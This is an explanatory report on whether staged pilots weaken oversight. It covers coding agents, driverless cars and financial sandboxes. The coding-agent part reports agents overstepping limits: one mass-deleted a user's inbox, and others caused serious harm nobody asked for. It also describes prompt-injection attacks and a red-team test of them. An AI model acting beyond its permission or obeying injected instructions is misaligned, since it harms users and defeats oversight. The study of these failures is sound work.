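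The contract's twelve-month term ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, although the amended Act would permit two. To get an extension, Doctronic had to apply at least 30 days before the term ended, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had to respond before it expired. In its published answers, which already cover the October pilots, the office says that any continuation requires its decision and is not automatic, but it gives no outcome. The Act also requires the office to report its agreements and findings to legislators before 30 November each year, so the reasons for extending the pilot or letting it lapse should become public.

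## Coding agents: how users supervise them as experience grows

Programmers who use AI agents decide for themselves when to stop checking everything the agent does, unlike doctors in Utah, who need to meet terms set by a contract and a state office before they may stop checking every renewal. Each programmer is in effect running a private staged pilot, with no pass mark or end date, and the agent's maker can measure what they do.

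A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by acting on a computer. To fix a bug, it may search the files, edit some, run the program, read the error message and try again. Under a cautious setting, it asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This was the default in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, until August 2026.

Approving an agent's actions is separate from reviewing its finished code, which may look the same even if the agent has deleted a folder or copied a password to a website. Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent do whatever the script contains. In 80 of the 290 user reports behind that paper, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request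 didn't show what the command would do to the files.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models. For Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules barred its researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude classify the content. To see how habits vary with experience, they took all users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and sorted their sessions by how many the user had already completed.

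Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

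The study also found that the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before shrinking somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, and the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the comparison is between dates rather than between new and experienced users, it can't show that anyone became more permissive with practice. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggested that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models.

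### Lost vigilance or a change of method

Habituation could explain the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would also explain why they interrupt more. Interviews with developers lend this some support. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent and review its work afterwards. A developer who does all this may supervise well without approving any individual commands.

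The interruption figures are weaker support than they look because they count interruptions per turn, and a turn can contain any number of actions. Suppose a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30. In every 1,000 actions, the new user has 100 turns and interrupts 5 of them, while the experienced user has about 33 turns and interrupts 3. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn but 40% less often per action. The rate per action falls whenever experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as new users' turns. Anthropic's post gives turn lengths only for all users together, so it doesn't show whether experienced users' turns are that much longer. The steady median turn length is little help, since an influx of new users would hold it down even if experienced users' turns were growing.

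The company found that users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a harmful action wasn't among the common reasons it listed. A user who often interrupts to improve the code may still pay no attention to which commands the agent runs.

Selection could produce the same curves even if no user changed their habits. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 between late September and the study's publication. People who distrusted the agent and checked everything had less reason to keep up that pace. If they stopped using it, automatic approval would become more common among the remaining users.

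Tasks also changed. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people used the agent more to deploy and run software and to analyse data. Harder work needs more human input, so interruptions could rise without users becoming more vigilant, a caveat given in a footnote to the February study. Deploying software can also do more damage than debugging, so each unchecked action may matter more.

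Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day had they known about it. But Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells the agent, and it ends its study by advising policymakers not to require human approval of every action. Anthropic also reports that its own staff's interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have needed to step in less often. To its credit, the company published the main objections to its interpretation alongside the results, but these objections leave the interpretation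 unproved.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether users replace approval with other kinds of supervision. If they do, those who give their agents the most freedom should use more of these other kinds. The paper reports a survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions they approved. None of 110 comparisons showed a statistically significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricted access. While 57% of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, only 20% said they logged or audited its actions.

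Developers who carefully read most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely as the rest to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% against 67%). The survey relies on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show a decline in oversight. But it counts against the idea that users make up for lighter approval by checking more carefully elsewhere.

Watching an agent also works only if the user can stop it in time. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Meta's director of AI safety saw an agent called OpenClaw start mass-deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

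### Experiments with planted errors

Usage records can't show what a reviewer missed. For that, researchers have to plant errors and count how many people catch them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

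That looks like rapid habituation, since it happened within a single session. If other kinds of review follow the same pattern, keeping a pilot short will do little to prevent it. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click fastest reach their fiftieth request soonest and may have been careless from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk.

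Even if the whole drop is real, repetition accounts for the smaller part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on, before they had seen many requests. A regulator who assumes that users review requests well at first and then get worse will overrate oversight in the first phase of a pilot.

Users do push back when an agent asks for approval in a form that suits them. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most single actions are harmless and a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, users seem to read the plans, which come once and in plain language.

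*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined the finished code. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one solution was correct, one had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and one had a hidden fault that they missed. In one task, for instance, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

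Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%), after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. This improvement is the opposite of what habituation predicts. Participants checked about as often as before, but more of their checks could have exposed the fault, and they interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may be specific to the laboratory, since one participant said the feedback had suggested "a trap in the questions". Even so, this is good evidence that reviewers learn with experience, provided someone tells them what they missed. Reviewers rarely get that feedback in ordinary work, because a hidden fault that nobody catches produces none.

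The same experiment suggests that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many hidden faults participants fixed, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners in the language fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants were usually confident even when they missed the fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those cases.

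In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, outright approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The paper's headline figure is a larger rise in approvals, from 27.9% to 42.4%, which compares the first tenth of all reviews with the last, ranked by how many the reviewer had already done. The busiest reviewers probably supply most of that last tenth, so the smaller rise is the safer estimate.

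Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation. They rule out some other explanations. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

Better agents would explain these findings equally well. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and comment less, without changing how they treated human code. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. The study did not measure code quality, a limitation noted in the paper, so it shows that approval rose but not that scrutiny fell too far. A follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether the wording of reviews could give early warning. Approval shifted before the wording did, and the wording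 changed differently from person to person, so a manager reading the reviews would have trouble spotting the drift.

People without programming experience fare no better at judging actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 of them and had one group write rules in advance for what an agent could do. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 required the agent to ask them first. In that group, agents took 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and a person had approved 133 of them.

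### Rehberger's warning

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance to the companies that build and use agents. He was concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about the problem, relays his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Rehberger argues that companies know a language model's output is unreliable, particularly when an attacker is involved, yet let it trigger consequential actions. Because nothing usually goes wrong, they lower their guard or drop human checks, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison wondered whether anyone would care until an attack caused real and well-publicised economic harm.

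Rehberger is right that a record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety here than it is for prescriptions. The 3/n rule assumes a constant chance of harm. With an attacker, that chance may stay close to zero for a million sessions and then jump when someone finds a method that works and decides to use it, so no number of sessions without incidents can put an upper limit on the later risk.

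One reply is that companies have relaxed their oversight because agents have become more reliable. In an interview that Willison published, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, recalled reading every request "extremely carefully" when the product was new, and credited each new model with letting the team delegate more. Better reliability addresses the worry about ordinary mistakes but not Rehberger's concern, since an agent can be excellent at its work and still obey a hidden instruction.

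A failed deliberate attack is better evidence that an agent is secure than a month without incidents. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its agents with 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested with auto mode on, which replaces most of the user's approvals with an automated check. Counting only the 72 scenarios, because repeats of one are hardly independent, puts the success rate below about 4%. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would lower that bound to about 0.4%. The firm had also tuned its attacks against a different Claude model, whereas a real attacker could tune them against the current one.

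The strongest reply is that companies lose little by dropping human approval if it never worked. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Even so, the bias would have to be large for human approval to be a safeguard worth defending.

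On this evidence, removing the request for approval did not in itself lower standards. Rehberger's point applies more strongly to the years when companies relied on that request without measuring whether it worked. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans for individuals and small teams have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment tested people who saw a stream of requests, so it does not show whether they would judge a rare request better, because it stands out, or worse, because they are out of practice.

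## Driverless cars: road permits, crashes and suspensions

A driverless car is an AI agent whose mistakes can kill someone within seconds. In early tests, a person usually sits behind the wheel ready to take over, and may have nothing to do for hours. US states decide whether and when a company may run the car without that person. California has regulated these tests since 2014, long enough to show how a regulator behaves after a trial becomes a business.

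### Light rules and staged permits

Under a 2015 order from Arizona's governor, companies could run automated cars on public roads, with or without anyone inside, provided that someone could direct the car if necessary. They didn't have to apply, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. A second order, on 1 March 2018, dealt mainly with cars that had nobody inside. Developers had to send the state a written statement that these cars met a few basic conditions, no later than 60 days after testing began. The state had no process for checking the statement.

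California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits. The first lets a company test with a trained driver who controls or actively monitors the car. The second, available since April 2018, lets it test with nobody inside, under continuous remote monitoring. The third, a deployment permit, lets the public use the cars. By January 2019 the DMV had granted 62 permits for testing with a driver, one for testing without a driver, and none for deployment.

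Companies that carry passengers also need approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. When the DMV widened the area where the robotaxi company Waymo could operate, Waymo still needed the commission's approval to start in San Diego, CBS News reported.

These permits resemble the steps of a staged pilot, but until 2026 California didn't require companies to earn each one with results from the one before. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that the earlier rules set no graduated path. The new rules, which the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require 50,000 test miles at each phase for ordinary cars.

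That is a low bar if its purpose is to show that a car is safe. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash rule out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study in which human drivers had about four crashes per million miles, so a car could be several times worse than a person and still have a fair chance of a clean record. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case that the DMV also requires, a structured argument that the car's hardware, software and operations are safe. The NTSB made a similar point to the federal transport department in 2018, writing that "on-road testing by manufacturers of new technology cannot serve to demonstrate safety". It wanted regulators to define what counts as safe before the pilots began.

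### The Tempe crash

The ride-hailing company Uber tested its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with two people in each. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything odd that the system did. In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew to one person. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told investigators that the smaller crew allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

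On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at 45 mph on its second lap of a test route when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classed her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, so only the operator could still act. She had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked up about one second before the car struck and killed the woman at 39 mph.

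The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber could have caught the distraction earlier, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Regular checks would probably have found more, so the company had good reason to doubt that operators were watching the road. It had no safety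 division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager, so the person responsible for getting cars on the road also judged whether enough people were watching them.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the common account of gradual complacency. The NTSB called the operator's behaviour a typical effect of automation complacency, citing research that people miss more failures when a system seldom fails. But evidence from one evening can't show whether her attention had declined over months of driving. Uber also deliberately removed the second person so that it could run more cars, and it defended the decision by citing the tablet, not a run of safe trips. That looks more like commercial pressure than the normalization of deviance. Either way, supervision inside the company weakened during the trial, and no state rule required Uber to report the change.

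Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later, on 26 March, so the state did have the power to stop a trial. The state did little beyond suspending Uber, and when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. The trial can hardly have weakened the state's oversight, because there was so little to begin with, but the state didn't learn much from it either.

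Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the circumstances of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. Under that guidance, a company testing above 25 mph must either have a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. Applying for the state's permit is voluntary, but all six developers testing there had applied. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

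### Cruise in San Francisco

By 2023, Waymo and the General Motors subsidiary Cruise were carrying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. That January, the county's transportation authority asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. The authority cited emergency calls about cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic for minutes or hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stoppages, because most happened late at night and few people would think to dial 911.

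San Francisco wanted the commission to set safety requirements before any expansion, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission nevertheless approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise in August. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and been in a collision with a fire engine.

The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California Assembly, the DMV avoided that more drastic step and agreed with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The DMV had been much less patient with Pony.ai, a smaller company that was still testing. In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. The fault turned out to be a rounding error in software that affected three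 cars.

A company with three affected cars lost its permit over an incident involving a traffic sign, while a commercial service kept its permit after a series of incidents, including one involving a fire engine. This is the best evidence in California's record that wide use makes a regulator slower to act, but it comes from only two companies, and their incidents differed. If a regulator can only withdraw a permit entirely or leave it in place, the same pattern would appear without any change in its attitude to risk, because withdrawing a permit is more disruptive as a service grows.

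On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again, dragging them 20 feet. Officials later alleged that Cruise had shown them video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise denied holding anything back. A spokesperson said the company had shared the material proactively and swiftly, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*.

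The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

Separate permits therefore let California send a company back to an earlier stage without expelling it. They also let the DMV stop, in an afternoon, a service the utilities commission had expanded ten weeks earlier over the city's objections. The remaining permit was of little use to a company whose business was selling rides. Cruise halted its robotaxis across the country and never regained permission to run without a driver in California, and General Motors eventually stopped funding it.

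Legislators responded to San Francisco's complaints with a 2024 law. It requires companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services, allows emergency officials to order driverless cars to avoid an area, and lets police write up a car that breaks traffic rules. Problems that appeared once cars were on the streets led to stronger oversight, as the learning claim predicts. But the city had described several of those problems to the commission in January 2023, before the expansion and the October crash.

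### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is now far larger than Cruise ever was. It made over a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, and Fortune put its city service at more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. In 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to keep them out of freeway construction zones. Despite the recall, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and video of it spread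 widely.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard" because of the recurring incursions. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 cases (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

The DMV treated the repeated incursions as proof that the fix had failed, and acted before anyone was injured. Normalization of deviance would have led it to accept them because nobody had been hurt. This counts against the claim that staged pilots weaken later oversight, particularly because Waymo was by then a familiar service with many regular users.

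Wide use does not seem to have slowed the DMV that month either. It acted five days after the later of the two November incidents, whereas it took 22 days to act after a Cruise crash that badly injured a pedestrian. But nearly six months passed between the first incursions and the ban, and freeway rides stopped and restarted in that time. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts November's halt as the second in California that year. The DMV may have been right to let Waymo try a repair first, but construction workers were at risk while it found out whether the repair worked.

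The April 2026 rules probably made the ban easier to impose. They let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, area, road types or weather conditions, or require it to put a person back in the car. Under the old rules, officials would have had to shut down all of Waymo's driverless service in the state or negotiate, as they did with Cruise. Instead they withdrew only the permission for driverless freeway rides. City rides and freeway testing with trained staff on board continued, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where California's order did not apply.

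The restriction has no end date and stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway can take one through the city or ride with a human driver. That makes it much easier to stop using the AI here than it would be in Utah, where some patients might have no doctor to go back to. Stopping would get harder if cities had few human drivers left for hire.

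### The crash figures

Waymo's safety record gives regulators a reason to be lenient. The company calculates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or roughly 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists.

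The 1,026 is an estimate, unlike the 185 actual events, and depends on the human drivers and roads that Waymo chose for comparison. The study that TechSpot describes is independent work by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, and it also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objects that crash data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Results may also vary by city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception.

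Even with these reservations, the method alone is unlikely to explain a reduction this large, but the result doesn't answer every question a regulator has. Waymo opened freeways to passengers only in 2025, so most of the 271 million miles were probably driven on city streets. Severe injuries are also rare in the data. Of the 218 injury crashes that all autonomous-vehicle companies had reported to the federal government since 2021, 183 involved minor injuries and seven serious ones. The crash count also excludes cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anybody, so the incidents that led to the freeway ban would not have changed the 82% figure. This is a good reason to collect data on more than crashes.

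### What regulators had to learn from the companies

For years California did not collect much of that other data. Under the 2018 rules, companies that were testing cars had to report crashes and disengagements (when the automated system switched off or a person took over) to the DMV. State rules required neither once a company had a deployment permit, so the duty to report ended just as the number of cars and passengers began to grow. The damage was limited because federal rules still required crash reports and the DMV continued to receive crash data. But the California Assembly notes that the DMV knew about cars stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports.

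Critics cited by the NTSB argued that a company could improve its disengagement count by making its system slower to disengage, which would leave a car driving itself for longer in situations it was handling badly, while a more cautious company would look worse. The 2026 rules dropped these counts. Companies must now report system failures, miles travelled and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it, including how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report crashes under every type of permit, even if the federal reporting requirement ends.

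California now gets more information, largely because it ran the trial long enough to see what its first rules had missed. But most of the new reports still come from the companies, and even a police officer's complaint reaches the DMV through them. Since January 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can leave a notice in the vehicle, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can ask for video of the incident. After Cruise, it has reason to ask for the whole recording and compare it with any footage from other drivers.

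## Financial regulatory sandboxes since 2015

Regulatory sandboxes started in finance, and some firms left the early ones years ago. Those firms' history can therefore show whether a regulator returns to its normal rules after a trial ends.

Regulators had allowed similar trials before anyone called them sandboxes. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies test mobile money under relaxed rules and close supervision. It issued formal guidelines on electronic money five years later. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up a standing programme for such trials, which opened for applications in 2016. By November 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, as Nabil reports in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (2024).

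### How the British sandbox works

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm must show that its product is within the regulator's remit, genuinely new, good for consumers and ready to test, and that the firm needs the regulator's support. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied in the first two rounds and 50 were accepted. Entry has since become harder. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* gives an acceptance rate of 13% for 2025, which works out at about a dozen firms. The FCA now often rejects peer-to-peer lending and "buy now, pay later" schemes because these products have become conventional.

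Each accepted firm works with a case officer to design a small test with a time limit. Most start-ups in the early rounds needed a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the activities in the test and caps their volume. The FCA used this tool most. It can also explain how it would interpret a rule, or waive one of its own rules, but not national or international law. If none of that is enough, it may write a letter promising not to take enforcement action. According to the FCA's guide for applicants, *Regulatory Sandbox*, the letter lasts only as long as the test, covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action and leaves the firm liable to its customers.

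The FCA also sets safeguards for each test. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another firm tested software that gives financial advice. Customers received the software's report straight away, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. This let the firm record what the software advised on its own without exposing anyone to bad advice.

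Every firm must also have an exit plan to end the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few customers had signed up. After the test, each firm sends the FCA a final report and, if it wants to continue, usually applies for a full licence.

Early evidence suggests that the FCA did not simply admit firms on easier terms. Some start-ups wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests, but many of them couldn't meet the initial requirements for becoming an insurer. The FCA kept those requirements, and these firms could instead act as intermediaries for an established insurer. This is the FCA's own account, but the regulator had little reason to publicise a difficulty that might put off applicants.

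The FCA also learned first-hand that banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of new firms, and that volatile prices and uncertain transaction times limited the use of digital currencies for payments. It has since begun to test stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, in a group of firms at once to gather comparable evidence before Britain's new rules for crypto-assets take effect. It should learn more this way than from a series of unrelated tests.

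The FCA, however, mostly measured success by how the firms did. Of the firms in the first round, 75% completed their tests, about 90% of these were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment. The 2017 report also confirms that every test kept to the standard safeguards, but doesn't give the number of customers who lost money or complained.

### What the funding studies measure

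The best-known independent evaluation, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), has the same limitation. It examined whether entering the British sandbox helped young firms raise money. Most of the team worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

The FCA admits firms that look promising, so simply comparing them with firms outside the sandbox would be misleading. Because the FCA admitted them in five groups between 2016 and 2019, the economists could instead compare firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later. This comparison covered 56 firms. In a second comparison, the economists matched 54 of the entrants with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry and location.

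The two comparisons produced nearly the same estimates. Sandbox entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000 for an average deal. It also increased a firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter by about three percentage points, from a base of about 6%. The effect faded after around two years.

The 15% figure is harder to interpret than the second one. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and the study added one to every amount so that it could take logarithms of the zeros. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether amounts are counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the 15% estimate.

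The later version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox entrants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also reports positive externalities, or benefits beyond the participants.

None of this tells a regulator whether customers were safe. Investors may put money into a lender precisely because it charges borrowers more than they realise. Nor do the results say anything about oversight, since firms could have raised the same sums whether the FCA's supervisors grew stricter or stopped paying attention. Cornelli and colleagues were open about part of this, and wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Even so, supporters of the newer sandboxes for AI cite the funding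 result as evidence that the model works, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

### Do sandboxes make risky products look safe?

The timing of the extra funding supports one of the critics' arguments. Funding rose most in the first two quarters after entry, when a firm would have had few test results, if any. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission acts as a certificate of quality. Investors apparently responded to the FCA's decision to run a trial rather than to the trial's results.

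The political economists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska call the British sandbox a form of "riskwashing". They argue that a regulator's engagement with a product, even if superficial, makes the product look less risky. The Regulatory Review reports a similar complaint, that sandboxes create a false appearance of legitimacy without properly addressing risks to the whole financial system.

The official approval that sandbox admission lends a firm may be deserved. The FCA turned down about two-thirds of its early applicants, and a case officer went through each plan, so an investor who treats admission as good news is probably right. An ordinary licence also lends a firm official approval, and few people object to that. The objection to sandboxes therefore depends on whether people read more into admission than the FCA has checked. Funding data can't settle this because it reflects the decisions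 of professional investors, who know what a sandbox is, while a customer choosing a savings app may not.

*The Sandbox Paradox* points out that a sandbox must offer some regulatory relief to be worth joining, but this relief gives admitted firms an advantage over similar firms that the regulator left out. Firms with this advantage have a reason to lobby to keep it when the trial ends.

Allen goes further and objects to the aim of promoting innovation. In Allen's view, many financial start-ups offer little beyond a slick app and often profit by avoiding consumer-protection rules that their competitors have to follow. If so, a trial that waives those rules preserves the firm's main source of profit, and the firm may have no viable business once the rules apply again. Allen would rather have regulators make new products meet existing standards, even if that slows innovation somewhat.

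Nabil defends sandboxes on the grounds that officials learn from them and then change or repeal badly fitting rules for everyone. The Philippine guidelines are a good example. But Nabil concedes that many American sandboxes have had trouble attracting applicants and using their findings for wider reform, and warns that a large number of sandboxes doesn't show that they have worked. According to Allen, Arizona's financial sandbox had produced thirteen alumni in five years and had one participant in early 2025.

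Regulators have also found sandboxes expensive. In the 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. Allen cites a World Bank survey from the same year, conducted with the same Cambridge centre, as further evidence that running costs were higher than many regulators expected. Much of this effort can go to waste. When a network of 23 regulators tried to run tests across borders, it handled 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two led to a live test.

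Sandboxes affect oversight elsewhere because their main expense is skilled staff. An official who spends a month helping one start-up design its test can't spend that month inspecting lenders that already have millions of customers. The trial may still be worthwhile if it leads to a better rule for the whole industry, but a regulator that runs many trials and changes few rules has probably weakened its supervision elsewhere.

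### Canada's lasting exceptions

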